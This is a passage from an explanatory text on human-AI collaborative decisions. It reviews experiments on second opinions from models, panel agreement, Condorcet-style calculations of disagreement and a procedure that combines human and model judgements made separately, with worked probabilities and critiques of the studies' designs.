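The same problem arises between the doctor and the model. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls it *correlation neglect* to treat one's own evidence and the AI's as independent when they overlap. In the previous section, a sign the doctor found on examination raised the example patient's probability from 0.45 to 0.71. If the sign is merely a visible effect of the marker level, the model's prediction already reflects it, and the probability should stay at 0.45.

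Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) analyse such decisions mathematically in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. They show that a more capable AI can make a person less accurate if that person neglects the overlap. Trusting the AI too little can partly compensate for the double counting, so correcting only the lack of trust could make decisions worse.

### Early experiments with a second opinion

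The first experiments mostly concerned disagreement. In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) asked 178 people to decide whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. All participants saw the same model's predictions. Some also saw the words that supported each prediction, and others saw those words plus a second model's opposite prediction and the words that supported it. The two models were of different types but were trained on the same data, and their accuracies were 87% and 79%.

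People who saw the second model followed wrong predictions significantly less often than those who saw one model's explanation. Seeing arguments on both sides does not fully explain the effect, because another group saw the first model's evidence for and against its own prediction and still followed more wrong predictions than the group that saw the second model. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

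Reingold and colleagues take the unchanged accuracy as a sign that the second model did more than make people reject advice. But the first model was right about 12 of the reviews and wrong about 8. If accuracy stayed exactly the same, then for every three percentage points less often that participants followed wrong predictions, they must have followed right ones two points less often. The two models also disagreed about every review in the experiment, so participants could not use disagreement to tell which predictions deserved more doubt. Outside the experiment, the models disagreed on only 10% of reviews, and the more accurate one would usually have been right about a larger share of them than in this selection.

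*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) measured the drawbacks of second opinions. In its first experiment, 428 people judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with help from a model that was right on 15 of them. Three groups also saw judgements from other people, who were chosen because they agreed with the model on about 77%, 50% or 30% of the reviews, depending on the group.

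All three kinds of second opinion reduced overreliance and increased underreliance, and accuracy did not change significantly. The fall in overreliance was larger in standardised terms than the rise in underreliance, but there were three times as many correct predictions to reject as incorrect ones to accept. A second experiment with 516 people gave similar results when the second opinion was labelled as coming from another AI model.

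The group with 30% agreement received poor second opinions. A second opinion that agrees with the model on only 6 of the 20 reviews can be right about at most 11, even if the model got all 6 of those right. The group's results are therefore weak evidence of how people would respond to a second model as good as the first.

In a third experiment with 336 people, some participants could request a second opinion. Those who did so at least once relied less on wrong predictions without rejecting more right ones, but only if the second opinions usually agreed with the model. People probably have some idea of when they need help. However, these participants chose to ask, so they may have differed from people who never did.

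### Agreement that did not predict accuracy

Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment, whose overall results appear earlier, also tested the effect of showing people whether the parts of a system agree. The researchers gave GPT-5.1 each car's asking price three times, once with the photographs, once with the specifications, and once with both. The answer based on both was the overall advice. Three automotive experts decided whether the price was actually reasonable.

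The two partial assessments agreed on 32 of the 64 cars and disagreed on the other 32. The overall advice was right for 24 cars (75%) in each set. Each participant judged 16 cars, eight from each set. Half the participants saw the partial assessments. Half of those who saw them, and half of those who did not, also received explanations. The table combines the groups with and without explanations.

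| Partial assessments | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed, hidden | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Agreed, shown | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Disagreed, hidden | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Disagreed, shown | 69.4% | 46.7% |

When people could see that the parts agreed, they followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Seeing that the parts disagreed made almost no difference, although Mishra and colleagues had expected this to be more useful. For the cars on which the parts agreed, the gap between how often people followed right and wrong advice fell from 8.3 to 5.0 percentage points. Correct decisions about these cars still rose by 3.8 points, because most of the advice was right. Across all the cars, the rise was 2.2 points and could have been due to chance.

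Because accuracy was kept at 75% in both halves, the persuasive effect of agreement can be separated from its value as evidence. If the advice had been more accurate when the models agreed, it would have been impossible to tell whether people followed it because agreement was persuasive or because they correctly judged agreement to be informative.

The participants' behaviour was more reasonable than it looks, because nobody told them that agreement was uninformative in this design and they received no feedback from which to learn it. In many real systems, advice probably is more accurate when the parts agree. If the advice had been right for 85% of the cars in that half, and people had followed right and wrong advice at the same rates as in the experiment, showing agreement would have raised correct decisions there by 5.9 points instead of 3.8.

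The experiment also leaves open whether people would heed disagreement if it predicted errors. The photograph-based assessments tended to rate prices as reasonable, so some participants may have stopped treating a conflict with the specifications as a warning. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the parts only when they disagree. This would avoid the extra persuasion, but it would not have helped anyone in their experiment catch an error.

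### Panels of decision trees

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested something closer to a stability display. They used individual decision trees from a random forest as advisers, and kept only trees that were right on exactly 35 of the 50 test cases. The trees shared a method and a training set of 500 cases, but differed because of random sampling of the cases and inputs. Single trees usually vary more than refitted forests do, so a panel of refitted forests would be unanimous more often.

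In the main study, 260 people saw advice from one, three or five decision trees. Each person did one of three tasks for 50 cases: predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed-dater would want to see a partner again. They answered once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. The screen presented each tree as a separate AI, with a short explanation written by the language model GPT-4o.

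Before seeing any advice, participants were right 64% of the time on average. In the income task, final accuracy was 70.6% with one tree and 73.7% with three. In the dating task, median accuracy rose from 64% to 68%. Both differences were significant, but panel size made no significant difference in the reoffending task. Five trees were not significantly better than one in any task.

These gains do not show that seeing the agreement helped, because people with three advisers may have received better advice. A majority of three trees is usually right more often than one tree. If the trees' errors were independent, a majority of three would be right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%, although trees from one forest will do less well. To find out whether seeing the agreement helped, the study would have needed a group that saw only the majority's answer.

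Unanimity strongly affected how people used this advice. The table shows relative reliance on the majority in panels of three, and discrimination as defined in the previous section. The discrimination values are approximate because the other two columns are averages over participants.

| Task and panel | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, unanimous | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
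| Income, split | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Reoffending, unanimous | 0.54 | 0.42 | −0.04 |
| Reoffending, split | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| Dating, unanimous | 0.59 | 0.32 | −0.09 |
| Dating, split | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.02 |

In the income task, people whose first answer was wrong almost always switched when a unanimous panel gave the right answer. But people whose first answer was right also switched about four times in five when a unanimous panel gave the wrong one. Discrimination is close to zero in every row, so people could hardly tell right advice from wrong among cases with the same level of agreement.

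Participants could still benefit from seeing the agreement, because it predicted accuracy in this study. Unanimous panels were more accurate than the participants, so it made sense to follow them more often than split panels. A doctor could use agreement between refits in the same way if the hospital had checked on past patients that predictions with more agreement were right more often.

Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the lack of further gains with five trees to confusion. Participants' accuracy improved after advice from panels that split 4–1, but not significantly after a 3–2 split, when they mostly kept their own answers. A simpler explanation is that a 3–2 majority is right only as often as a single tree if the trees are independent and equally accurate, because two of its votes cancel out the two dissenting ones. At 70% accuracy, such a majority would be little better than the participants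 were on their own.

The researchers also conclude that a single dissenting adviser reduces the pressure to conform. For reoffending and dating, people did follow the majority less when one adviser dissented, but the researchers did not assign dissent at random, and trees disagree more about difficult cases. It is also reasonable to give a 4–1 majority less weight than a unanimous one. There is little direct evidence that people felt pressure. On average, they rated the pressure they felt between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. Only three of 18 correlations between switching and either felt pressure or the AI's perceived intelligence were significant, and about one would be expected by chance.

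Another 88 people saw panels of three with human faces, names and a conversational tone. Neither their accuracy nor their reliance differed significantly from that of people who saw the plain panels.

### How often good advisers disagree

If users treat every disagreement between models as a warning, they will doubt many good answers. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often such disagreements should occur. By Condorcet's 1785 theorem, the probability that the majority of a group of independent advisers is right approaches 1 as the group grows, provided each adviser is right more than half the time.

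For K advisers who are each right with probability p, and q = 1 − p, the probability that at least two are on each side is

P(split) = 1 − p^(K−1)(Kq + p) − q^(K−1)(Kp + q).

The two subtracted terms cover panels that are unanimous or have one dissenter, so a split here means at least two dissenters. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, but the user sees a split in about 61%. With ten advisers who are each right 80% of the time, the user sees a split in 62% of cases.

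The probability of a split also approaches 1 as the panel grows. With each added adviser, the chance of a wrong majority eventually shrinks by a factor of about 2√(pq), and the chance of a unanimous or nearly unanimous panel by a factor of about p. If p is below 4/5, the chance of agreement shrinks faster, so a split eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority. This happens at 6 advisers if each is right 60% of the time, at 14 if each is right 70% of the time, and never if each is right at least 80% of the time.

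The crossover is of limited use to a designer because a split panel can still have a correct majority. Sasahara and colleagues propose it only as a guide to which panel sizes to test. They also don't settle how people respond when panels split more often.

The size of the majority is more informative about a single case. If each adviser is right with probability p and wrong with probability q, the odds that a majority leading by m votes is right are (p/q)^m, whatever the size of the panel. With 14 advisers at 70%, the majority is right 93.8% of the time before anyone sees the votes. An 8–6 vote reduces this to 84.5%, the same as for two advisers who agree, so it is reasonable to trust a narrow majority less. But with three advisers at 80%, a 2–1 majority is still right 80% of the time, so a lone dissenter is no reason to trust the majority less than a single adviser.

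This formula would badly mislead a doctor who applied it to refits. The example patient's refits split 7 to 3 for "do not treat", a lead of four. If ten independent advisers, each right 80% of the time, split this way, the majority would be right 99.6% of the time, but the original model gives "no event" a probability of only 0.55. The refits all use the same inputs, which leave the outcome uncertain, and their average accuracy over many patients does not apply to a patient this close to the threshold.

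Developers can use the calculation to check whether models' errors are independent. Three independent models that are each 80% accurate should all agree in 52% of cases. If they all agree in 90%, they may be making the same errors. Sasahara and colleagues warn that easy cases and unequal accuracies can also make disagreement rarer, so developers have to allow for these before concluding that the models are dependent.

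### Keeping human and model judgements separate

Instead of showing people advice and hoping that they weigh it correctly, a hospital could combine judgements made separately. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analyse a procedure they call the hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A person and a model judge the case without seeing each other's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
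3. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the model's answer either, decides.

If each person is right with probability h, the model with probability a, and all errors are independent, the procedure is right with probability

ha + h²(1 − a) + (1 − h)ah.

The three terms are the probabilities that the first person and the model agree on the right answer, that they disagree and a second person correctly sides with the first, and that they disagree and the second person correctly sides with the model. If the first person's accuracy is h = 0.75 and the model's is a = 0.80, the overall accuracy is 0.86, which is higher than either achieves alone. The second person has to decide 35% of cases.

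Berger and colleagues tested the procedure by recombining more than 41,000 judgements from ten existing data sets, on subjects including skin cancer diagnoses, colonoscopies, fake videos and predictions of rearrest. In all ten, the procedure was more accurate than showing people the advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 points on average. The second person had to decide 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the data set.

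The gain came from cases where the person's first answer differed from the model's. Disagreements where the model was right made up about 21% of all cases, and those where it was wrong made up about 13%.

| In disputed cases | Advice shown to one person | Second person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer right when the model was right | 34% | 71% |
| Final answer right when the model was wrong | 80% | 47% |
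| Discrimination | 0.14 | 0.18 |

The second people were hardly better at telling when the model was right. They sided with it more often because they had no earlier answer to defend, and this helped because the model was right in most disputes. When the model was wrong, the procedure did worse than advice. Using these rounded averages, the second person settles a dispute correctly in about 21% of all cases, compared with about 17.5% for people shown advice. Always siding with the model would also give 21%. The procedure did better than the model alone in some data sets, but on average much of its advantage over advice seems to come from giving the model more weight.

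The percentages also show that the judgements were not independent in the way the formula requires, because the second person was right less often on cases the model got wrong. Keeping the answers separate prevents the model from influencing people, but both can still make the same mistake for the same reason.

The procedure had one advantage in this comparison, because a second person contributed to about a third of its decisions while the people shown advice worked alone. A hospital with enough staff for two opinions would also want to know how well two people do when both see the advice. The people who broke the ties in this analysis had judged the cases for other studies and did not know that anyone disagreed about them. A senior hospital doctor who receives only disputed cases would know that each one is difficult.

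Berger and colleagues also compared the procedure with advice that came with explanations. The procedure was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons, similar in two and less accurate in three. Those three all involved spotting fake hotel reviews, which people on their own did correctly only 51% of the time. Doctors' unaided judgements may also be too inaccurate to settle a disagreement about an outcome such as a heart attack within ten years.
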